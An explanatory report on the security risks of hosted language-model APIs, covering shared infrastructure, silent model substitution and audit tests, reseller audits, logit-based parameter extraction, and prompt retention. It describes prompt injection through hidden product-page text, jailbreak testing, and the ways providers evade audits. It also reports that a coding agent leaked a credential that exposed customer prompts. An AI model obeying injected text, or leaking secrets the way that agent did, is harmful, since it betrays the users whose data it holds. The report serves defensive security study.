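# Security risks of hosted language-model APIs: hidden internals, shared infrastructure and connected tools

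## How a hosted language-model API works and whom its customer must trust

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The largest models need more hardware than most organisations own, so customers usually pay a provider that runs one. They reach the model over the network through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends work to another, and usually pay by the token. A model offered this way is called a hosted API. Guan (2026) observes in *AEX*, a proposal for signing the answers of such services, that most use of language models now takes this form, and that customers therefore depend on the provider for the integrity of an answer as well as its speed.

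An endpoint is the network address at which one provider offers one model. Several providers may run endpoints for the same open model. A tenant is one of several customers whose requests run on the same machines. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware and serving software that the user's organisation controls.

Customers of a hosted API face three sources of risk. First, they cannot inspect the model, the software that runs it or the instructions the provider adds, so they have no direct way to check what produced an answer. Second, their requests pass through the same processors and memory as other customers' requests, and a software fault or a difference in timing can leak information from one customer to another. Third, many customers connect tools, such as web search or a mailbox, and whoever writes those tools or the text they return can influence what the model does.

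### From the customer's program to the engine

Suppose an insurer's program sends a claim letter to a hosted model and asks for a summary. The program packs the letter into a structured message with the name of the model, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of any tools, and an API key, the secret string that tells the provider which account to charge. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each new turn of a conversation includes everything that came before it. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe this for the hosting service of the network company Cloudflare in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. A single request late in a long exchange can therefore expose the whole exchange. The customer can inspect everything up to this point, but the key needs guarding. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language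 models, lists theft of the key among the ways to impersonate a legitimate user.

The request may go first to a router or gateway, an intermediary that accepts requests through one API and passes them to one of several providers. Encryption protects the request between the customer and the router, and between the router and the provider, but the router itself handles readable text. It may alter or record that text for legitimate reasons. Guan describes middleware that fills in default settings, inserts policy instructions or keeps an audit log. The customer sees only the answer and any labels the router attaches, and must trust that the router sent the request unaltered to the named model and kept no copy.

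The encrypted connection ends at the provider's front end, where software checks the API key and the customer's usage limits. The machine that decrypts the request may belong to another company. For example, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests to its American and European regional addresses within the chosen region. The customer's program can verify that it has connected to a server entitled to use the provider's domain name, but it can't verify anything beyond that server.

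Sometimes the company that hosts a model did not develop it, so the customer has to consider both firms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies developers' models into accounts that only its Bedrock hosting team operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developers therefore have no access to customers' prompts or to the answers. But to use certain models, customers must accept a retention mode under which Bedrock may keep their data and share it with the model's developer. A customer can look up the retention setting but cannot see whether anyone violates it.

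Next the provider assembles the full prompt. OpenAI puts its own hidden system message first, followed by tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. Customers know from the documentation that this message exists, but they cannot read it, and OpenAI subtracts its tokens from the count of reused tokens it reports to them.

Filters then examine the request, and often the answer too. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of developer documentation, describes classifiers that can decline a request before or during output. The response then includes a refusal code and usually a policy category. Customers can choose to have another Claude model answer instead. The response identifies the model that served it, but Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model. After a switch, later turns may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those responses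 lack the marker that showed the first switch, so a program that checks only for that marker will miss them.

OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks, and it may block one end user or, after repeated violations, the customer's whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex was current, describes rerouting some requests to another model. On-screen notices of rerouting at first appeared only in an early test version of OpenAI's command-line program. A customer can record refusals, delays and labels, but a missing label is weaker evidence because it is informative only if the provider adds a label every time a filter acts.

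The scheduler is the last step before the engine, and it picks the machine that will run the request. OpenAI's scheduler chooses based on current load and a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens. Cloudflare's load balancer estimates how many tokens each machine is already handling. The customer can measure the time to first token (TTFT), which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. The customer does not learn which machine did the work, what numerical precision it used, or who else it was serving at that moment.

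### Prefill, decode and the reason for sharing

The inference engine is the software that loads the model, schedules requests and produces tokens; vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source examples. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of Alibaba Cloud's model service, describes the engine's two phases. During prefill, the engine processes every token of the prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time, processing only the token added in the previous step.

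Decode can work this way because the engine saves intermediate results in the KV cache. The cache holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that each layer of the model computes for every token and uses again when processing later tokens. Without the cache, the engine would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire text at every step.

Prefill requires heavy arithmetic, while decode does little arithmetic per token but must read the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from the graphics processor's memory at each step. If the engine serves one request, it reads all those weights to produce one token. If it serves sixty-four together, which is called batching, the same read yields sixty-four tokens. Modern engines use continuous batching. As *SLIM* (2026), a study of serving performance, explains, the engine admits new requests and drops finished ones between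 steps, so short answers do not leave slots idle while long ones finish.

Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that its machines, running the open model Kimi K2.6 with a compressed cache, decoded 125 tokens per second for a single request and 2,192 per second for 64 requests at once. At those rates, a million tokens of output would occupy the machines for about two and a quarter hours if one customer had them alone, and for under eight minutes in the full batch. Batching therefore cuts machine time per token by a factor of 17.5, before counting prefill, although each customer waits longer because their output arrives at only about 34 tokens per second.

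Few customers could fill such a batch on their own. The weights of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, take up about 560 GB, and according to Chen and colleagues, just holding them in memory requires at least eight H100 processors. Leaving copies of a model idle is expensive, and Xiang and colleagues found that 17.7% of the processors in Alibaba's model market were reserved for rarely used models that received 1.35% of the requests. Their system, which switches each processor between several models, cut the processors needed for the models it served from 1,192 to 213.

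Memory for the KV cache limits how many requests can share the hardware. *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each at about 133 GB on the model Qwen3-32B, or a quarter of a megabyte per token (a fragment of text a few letters long). On another model, Hy3, a single request of 64,000 tokens takes 10 GB, according to *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling. To save memory, providers store the cache at lower precision and move parts of it elsewhere. Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate servers and sends the cache between them. It can also share caches across a cluster and keep them on solid-state drives. Data derived from a customer's prompt may therefore sit on several machines and remain there after the request ends.

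Customers who share a processor are separated largely by software. Cloudflare describes hundreds of requests reading and writing pages of the same physical cache, with the software recording which page belongs to which request. The engine can also reuse work through prefix caching, where a prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one skips part of prefill. The time saved can reveal that someone sent that text before. OpenAI states that it does not share caches across organisations, but its customers cannot see the cache to confirm this.

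The same prompt can produce different answers even with random choice switched off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batch size. Computers round when they add numbers of very different magnitude, so the order of addition affects the result, and the engine's routines change that order as the batch grows or shrinks. Other customers' traffic therefore alters the answer slightly, though none of their text leaks into it. This makes one changed answer poor evidence that the provider has changed the model. A self-hosted engine behaves the same way under varying load, but its operator can switch on a deterministic mode, such as the one in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), while on a hosted API only the provider can do so.

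### Tool calls, logs and the returning answer

Most programs request the answer as a stream, so tokens are sent back through any output filters and the router as the engine produces them. Sometimes the output is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function, such as one that looks up an insurance policy number. If the tool belongs to the customer, the customer's program runs it and sends the result in a new request, so the customer sees both the call and the result. If the tool runs on the provider's side, the provider runs it and passes the result to the model, and the customer sees only what the provider chooses to return.

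A provider-side tool call can involve other companies. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models discover and call tools on separate servers. OpenAI classes these servers as third-party services with their own data-retention rules. It also lists Merge API, another company's product, as a subprocessor for connectors, which let ChatGPT read or act in services such as file storage. Whatever a tool returns joins the prompt and goes through prefill like the rest, so outside text ends up beside the customer's own instructions.

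By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, and longer in some circumstances. The customer has little more than a log of its own requests and the responses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that this makes rigorous audit logging infeasible and incidents harder to detect. For example, an investigator cannot reliably tell prompt leakage from a hidden breakdown in the model's alignment, meaning its training to behave as intended.

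### Possible adversaries

Six kinds of adversary could exploit this path. They differ in where they stand and in how much access they need.

- Another tenant needs only an account. It sends ordinary requests and measures how the shared machines respond. Attackers have long used shared processor caches to spy on neighbouring virtual machines, as *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) recounts, and the KV cache offers a new version of the same opportunity.
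- A network observer, such as an internet provider or the operator of an office network, sees encrypted packets. It cannot read them, but it can record their sizes, timing and destination.
- An intruder or insider at the provider can reach the text wherever the provider's software handles it unencrypted. Researchers often assume something milder, an "honest-but-curious" provider. *AlienLM* (2026), a scheme for disguising prompts, supposes a company that runs the model faithfully but may log and analyse what customers send. That assumption fits worries about privacy. It does not cover a provider that quietly swaps the model.
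- An intermediary can read the request and the answer, rewrite either, or misstate which model replied.
- A tool's author receives whatever the model sends to the tool, and writes both the description by which the model selects it and the results that come back.
- The author of a document the model reads has no access to any machine on the path. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) gives the example of a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a dearer item. This is prompt injection: text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction.

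### Self-hosting as the baseline

Some of these dangers would remain if the customer ran the same model on its own machines, so hosting does not cause them. The hidden product-page instructions and a malicious tool would work just as well there, and the model would still have any flaws from its training. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on the service that runs it, and finds no run-time remedy for poisoned training data or a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off). These are risks of language models in general, though customers of a hosted API have fewer ways to investigate them.

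Other dangers depend on how the model is hosted. An organisation that runs its own engine knows which weights it loaded and what precedes the user's text. It also sets its own logging rules and doesn't process its requests in batches with those of outsiders. Its departments may still share a server and its cache, which makes them tenants in the technical sense. Renting a whole server from a cloud company and installing an engine on it falls somewhere in between, because the customer controls the software but not the physical machine.

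Self-hosted models also face attackers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) considers three for models run locally: an unprivileged program under the same user account, another client on the network, and a supplier of a malformed model file. An organisation that downloads weights must also check that they are genuine, since an attacker can offer a poisoned copy of a popular model on a look-alike website. The serving software is often the same open-source code that commercial hosts use, but the organisation must patch it itself.

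## Silent model changes and substitution, and how to detect them

Customers choose a hosted model by putting its name in each request, but the provider decides what runs under that name. It can update the model's weights or fine-tune them by training the model further on new examples. It can send requests to a different model when the named one is busy, or add hidden instructions before the customer's prompt. It can also apply quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money but sometimes reduces quality. A faulty software release can change the answers accidentally, and a dishonest seller can run a cheap model and charge for an expensive one.

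Providers often don't tell customers about such changes. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed an optimisation that could alter the answers. Together.ai mentioned quantisation, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a similar question arrives.

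Silent changes matter for security because a safety test applies only to the system that was tested. If an insurer checks that a hosted model refuses to give one claimant's details to another, and the provider then changes the weights or the hidden instructions, the insurer no longer knows whether the model will refuse, even though the model name in its requests is the same. A change made for one purpose can also affect unrelated behavior. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, and a statistical test detected a shift in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. They did not measure safety, but the result gives little reason to assume that a coding update leaves refusals unchanged.

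### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and routing around the model weights, which had not changed.

- From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, and those servers gave worse answers.
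- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English question could receive an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
- In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token and removed an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

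The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some customers had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

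Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's public status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations. That was 38 days after the first fault began. Anthropic's own benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

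Anthropic had the weights and a record of every software release, and it still needed weeks to diagnose the problem. It states in its postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But a customer who saw worse answers that August had only their own requests and the answers to go on, so they could not have distinguished a bug from deliberate cost-cutting.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

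Several obvious checks are weak. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested them on open models, where they could compare each original with a quantised copy.

- Asking the model what it is. Models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Llama usually changed even the family name.
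- Recognising its style. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Between an original and its quantised copy, the same kind of classifier scored about 50%, no better than a coin toss.
- Comparing benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.
- Looking for identical answers with random choice switched off. Over 100 questions, commercial hosts' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy of the same model. Differences in hardware, software and batch size are enough to cause this.

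Because an honest provider's answers vary, an auditor has to test whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. One set comes from a trusted reference and the other from the endpoint under test. For an open model, the reference can be a copy running on the auditor's own machine. For a closed model, it can only be answers saved earlier from the same endpoint, which can reveal a change but cannot show that the model was the advertised one to begin with. The auditor then chooses a false-alarm rate, often 5%, which is the highest acceptable probability of flagging an honest provider. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

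Gao and colleagues used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k that scores how similar two answers are. If a and a′ are answers from the reference, b and b′ are answers from the endpoint, and E stands for an average over many pairs, then

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last measures how similar answers from different sources are. If both sources run the same model, the terms cancel. For a yes-or-no question, k can be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference returns "yes" half the time and the endpoint returns "yes" 90% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5, so the MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

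For longer answers, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. To find out how large an MMD could arise by chance, an auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times. If the real value exceeds nearly all the values from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

The researchers first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They gave five open models 25 fragments of Wikipedia text to continue, and collected an average of ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each fragment. The altered versions were either quantised or watermarked (the software had adjusted word choices to leave a hidden statistical pattern). Median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, although the test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Replacing one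 model with another was easier to detect, with 100% power except between members of the Llama family, where it fell to about 75% for some pairs.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, and 11 failed. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about those companies today. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause, which might be quantisation, a different sampling setting or a software error.

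This design has a weakness if the provider is dishonest, because asking the same question ten times looks like an audit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one answer per prompt from the endpoint and drew their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Their test works in four steps:

1. Send each of 100 prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the genuine model.
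2. Score every answer by how surprising the genuine model finds it. At each position, the genuine model ranks all possible tokens from likeliest to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
3. Find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores for that prompt. A score higher than 70 of them gets a value of 0.7.
4. Check whether those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. If it runs something else, the values tend to bunch up.

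Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods by allowing each 100 answers from the endpoint. They varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model, between zero and 100%, and averaged each method's statistical power over all shares. An average near 1 means that the method detects substitution even when the share is small.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
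| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Same model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests easily detected a jailbreak prompt, an instruction meant to switch off a model's refusals, because it changed answers to ordinary questions. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation, which providers may be tempted to use to save money. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results for 8-bit copies, but they used more answers (250 instead of 100), longer answers and a higher sampling temperature, which makes word choice more varied.

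Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. Llama-3.2-3B failed both tests at two hosts, Nebius and Novita. Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service failed the MMD test every time but passed the rank-based test in most trials. The MMD failures were caused by a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD result agreed with the rank-based one. A customer who had relied on the first MMD result would have wrongly accused the host of substituting the model.

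The rank-based test needs a genuine copy of the model, so it cannot check Claude, GPT or Gemini. Both tests compare distributions of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the auditor and provider share a sampling seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A shared seed would remove much of the variation that the tests have to average out, but the provider would have to cooperate.

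### When only some answers come from the substitute

A provider can send only a share q of requests to the cheaper model and the rest to the real one, which makes detection much harder than the share alone suggests.

In the yes-or-no example, the reference returns "yes" 50% of the time and the substitute 90%. If the substitute handles a share q of requests, the endpoint returns "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.4q, and the MMD is 0.32q². The MMD is therefore 0.32 at full substitution but 0.0032 at a 10% share. The gap in probabilities is ten times smaller at the lower share, and the MMD, as a squared distance, is a hundred times smaller.

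Zhu and colleagues prove that when the difference is small, the number of prompts their test needs is inversely proportional to a squared distance of this kind, so it grows roughly as 1/q². If 100 prompts are enough to detect full substitution, a 10% share needs about 10,000 and a 1% share about a million. With 10,000 prompts, the rank-based test also needs a million answers from the local copy.

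Querying the endpoint may still be cheap. The most expensive of Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia audits cost $0.14, so one a hundred times larger would cost $14. The bigger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect a 10% substitution also detects harmless differences, such as a stray space or a different chip's rounding, so the auditor would know that something differs but not whether it matters.

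By the same rule, detecting Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests, would have required about 15,600 times as many samples as detecting a fault that affected every request. At the peak of 16%, it would have required about 39 times as many. Sticky routing complicates both figures, because a test run in a single conversation might have reached the faulty servers repeatedly or not at all.

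The rule applies to differences that show up only in the average. If a single answer is enough to reveal the fault, like an English reply with Thai characters in it, the auditor only has to find one. When a fault affects 1% of answers, an auditor who collects about 300 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Cai and colleagues measured the effect of mixing on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of answers came from an 8-bit copy, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than accusing providers at random. They also considered three other ways to evade an audit:

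- The provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. This defeats benchmarks and identity questions completely.
- It can hide the sampling temperature. Scores usually fall as temperature rises, so an auditor who finds a low score cannot rule out an innocent setting.
- It can stop returning the probabilities behind each answer, which are better evidence than the text.

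The main advantage of the rank-based test is that it uses ordinary prompts once each, which makes the first trick harder. But Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew the method and diverted the prompts most likely to expose a substitution. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to customers works reliably against a determined provider. They favoured hardware that can prove which model is running, but a provider has to choose to install it.

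### Audits of unofficial resellers

The clearest evidence of apparent substitution comes from a grey market in model access. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell access in every country, and some customers find their prices too high. Unofficial resellers offer access under the same model names through their own accounts, usually without saying where the answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They found no verifiable identity for the operators of 15 of the services, and four had closed before the paper was finished.

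From September to December 2025 they tested three popular resellers in depth, with eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a set of crafted questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models. To check the tool, they built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that didn't. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, and it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model in 3% of tests. On the resellers, 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. If all 24 had served the advertised model, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one mismatch on average.

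In six of the 11 cases, the closest match was a weaker or cheaper model, which suggests fraud for profit. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled the version of DeepSeek that does not reason at length before answering. In the other five, the closest match was a larger model, a newer one or another version from the same family. Those customers still did not get what they ordered, but the seller may have been careless or may have found the other model easier to obtain.

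The model name that LLMmap returns may also be wrong. It matched the GPT-5 sold by two resellers to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Yet the resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues note that such a swap should produce a much larger gap. LLMmap can only choose from models in its database, so the resellers more likely used a capable model that was missing from it. LLMmap's result is therefore poor evidence that the answers came from GLM-4-9B, though it is still evidence that they did not come from an unaltered GPT-5.

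An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still perform much worse than the official service. All three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning disabled or sharply reduced to save money, but they could not confirm this. The three services fell short by almost the same amount, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

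Safety results also differed. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised by known jailbreak techniques and scored how harmful the answers were. With one technique, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A team that tested Gemini through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was. With another technique, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version 0.02, a small difference in practice.

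Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash and appeared to serve Gemini-2.5-flash instead. These figures cover three resellers over four months but do not cover companies that openly host models under their own names. Intermediaries that alter requests or answers in transit pose a separate risk.

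Zhang and colleagues recommend official access where it is available. For anyone who must use a reseller, they suggest an identity test, an MMD test, repeated benchmark runs and a check of who legally owns the service. After that, the customer should repeat a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and keep the raw answers. Some resellers now display a "model verification passed" badge, which shows at most that an endpoint passed once. A seller that recognises the test questions can pass by sending only those to the real model.

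### Output scores: a leak for the provider and evidence for the customer

The tests above use text because many APIs return nothing else. To generate each token of that text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as logprobs. Some also accept a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep an answer within a fixed format.

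Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these features reveal part of the model. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model calculates all their scores from a much shorter list of numbers, g. The length of g, often a few thousand, is the model's hidden dimension. The scores are W × g, where g changes with every prompt and W is a fixed table of weights that forms the model's last layer.

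A tiny model shows how scores can reveal the hidden dimension. Suppose it has three tokens and a hidden dimension of one, and it computes the three scores by multiplying a single hidden number by 1, 2 and −1. Plotted as points in three-dimensional space, its sets of scores all lie on one line, so anyone who sees a few of them can tell that they come from a single number. In the same way, the scores of a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 fill only a 4,096-dimensional slice, or subspace, of a 100,000-dimensional space. An observer with enough complete sets of scores can count the dimensions of that subspace.

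With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues did this to five of its models. They found the hidden dimensions of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. Recovering each model's entire last layer, apart from a mathematical transformation that the method could not resolve, cost $4 and $12. Finding the dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers did not extract the last layers of these versions, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the dimensions were right and asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reported finding the same leak independently. They estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

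The harm to providers seems limited. The hidden dimension gives competitors a clue about a model's size, and the last layer might help with later attacks. But Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers and no immediate practical consequence of exposing this one.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the leak is also useful to customers. Each model's scores occupy their own subspace, so an auditor can record it as a signature and check whether later scores still fit. If they don't, the provider has changed the last layer or replaced the model. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but stay within the same subspace, the last layer is probably the same, and a hidden instruction or another part of the model may have changed. Unlike the rank-based test, this works on closed models, because the auditor needs only earlier scores from the same endpoint. It also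 doesn't depend on style or benchmark questions.

Providers have restricted much of this access. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. Cai and colleagues also surveyed which probabilities each service returned in March 2025, but providers may have changed their settings since, and access can differ between models from the same company.

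| Probabilities returned per token, March 2025 | Services |
|---|---|
| Top 20 | OpenAI, DeepSeek |
| Top 5 | Google Vertex AI, Hugging Face, Anyscale |
| One | Together.ai, Cohere |
| None | Anthropic, AWS Bedrock, Mistral, Nebius |

For an open model, an auditor can still compare the twenty probabilities with those from a local copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, although different chips and software versions shift the values slightly. For a closed model, a customer can save the values for a fixed set of prompts and watch for sudden changes. But twenty values are too few to show whether a full set of scores lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace, which takes more than 4,096 values. The services in the last row give customers only text.

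The leak also remained possible despite the restrictions. Carlini and colleagues' best method without logprobs needed about fifteen times as many queries as their best with them, provided that the API still accepted a logit bias. They listed several milder defences, such as letting customers use logprobs or logit bias but not both in one request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Another was to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would block the attack and leave logprobs available. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer providers to keep the scores open, since customers who can check a model have more reason to trust it. However, the provider decides what the API returns, and it is harmed by any leak while the customer gets most of the benefit of an audit.

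## What happens to prompts after they arrive

Customers cannot tell from a model's answers whether a provider stores their prompts, although they can study the answers if they suspect that it has changed the model. The answers can be identical whether prompts are kept or deleted, so customers depend on the provider's terms. Most of the evidence about whether providers follow those terms comes from leaks, lawsuits and one large experiment in 2026.

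### Where copies remain

A prompt, or information about the customer who sent it, can end up in several places.

- Abuse-monitoring logs. Providers keep prompts and answers for a time so that they can investigate misuse.
- Debugging and test data. Engineers save real requests to test their software. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had saved samples during routine testing, in a private repository on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. One of its AI coding agents then put the repository's access credential into a public code project, and an outsider downloaded the samples.
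- Caches. Because a KV cache can outlast the request, a customer needs to know whether a promise to delete prompts covers it too.
- Stored conversations. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found an exposed storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, a company that offers access to AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider opened them. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, lists business documents among the contents.
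- Analytics suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which measured the use of OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI warned API customers that the stolen data might include their names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users* adds that the attacker got no chat content, passwords or records of API use.
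- Other companies' servers. Software makers often send their users' text to a separate model host. In November 2026 the host Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports.

### Retention terms and zero data retention

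By default, the large providers may keep API prompts for weeks. Anthropic's 2025 terms set the same 30-day limit as OpenAI's, but allowed Anthropic to keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its filters flagged them as breaking its usage policy. Under its 2025 policy for the Gemini API, Google kept prompts for 55 days to monitor for abuse. On Amazon Bedrock, the terms depend on the model. Providers revise these terms, so customers have to check the current version for each model and feature.

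A provider can keep a promise not to train on prompts and still store every prompt. Some providers' terms also allow more than customers may expect. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, has a clause in its terms under which it is not a breach of confidentiality to use or disclose confidential information to improve its algorithms or services.

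Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers and says that its staff cannot ordinarily review their content (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). ZDR makes misuse harder to spot because OpenAI's existing ZDR-compatible safety systems judge each interaction separately, and some serious risks may show up only across several. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it says can strengthen safeguards across interactions and remain compatible with ZDR.

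ZDR has several limits:

- An intruder on the provider's machines can still copy a request during processing. Encryption that excludes the operator is a different kind of protection.
- ZDR cannot cover features that work by storing data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files.
- Safety rules may create exceptions. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, describes the documentation of the router OpenRouter. Its definition of ZDR leaves room for essential safety processes. It also warns that a host may keep prompts to prevent abuse even when a customer has refused training.
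- The promise binds only the company that makes it. If that company forwards the request, the next one has its own terms.

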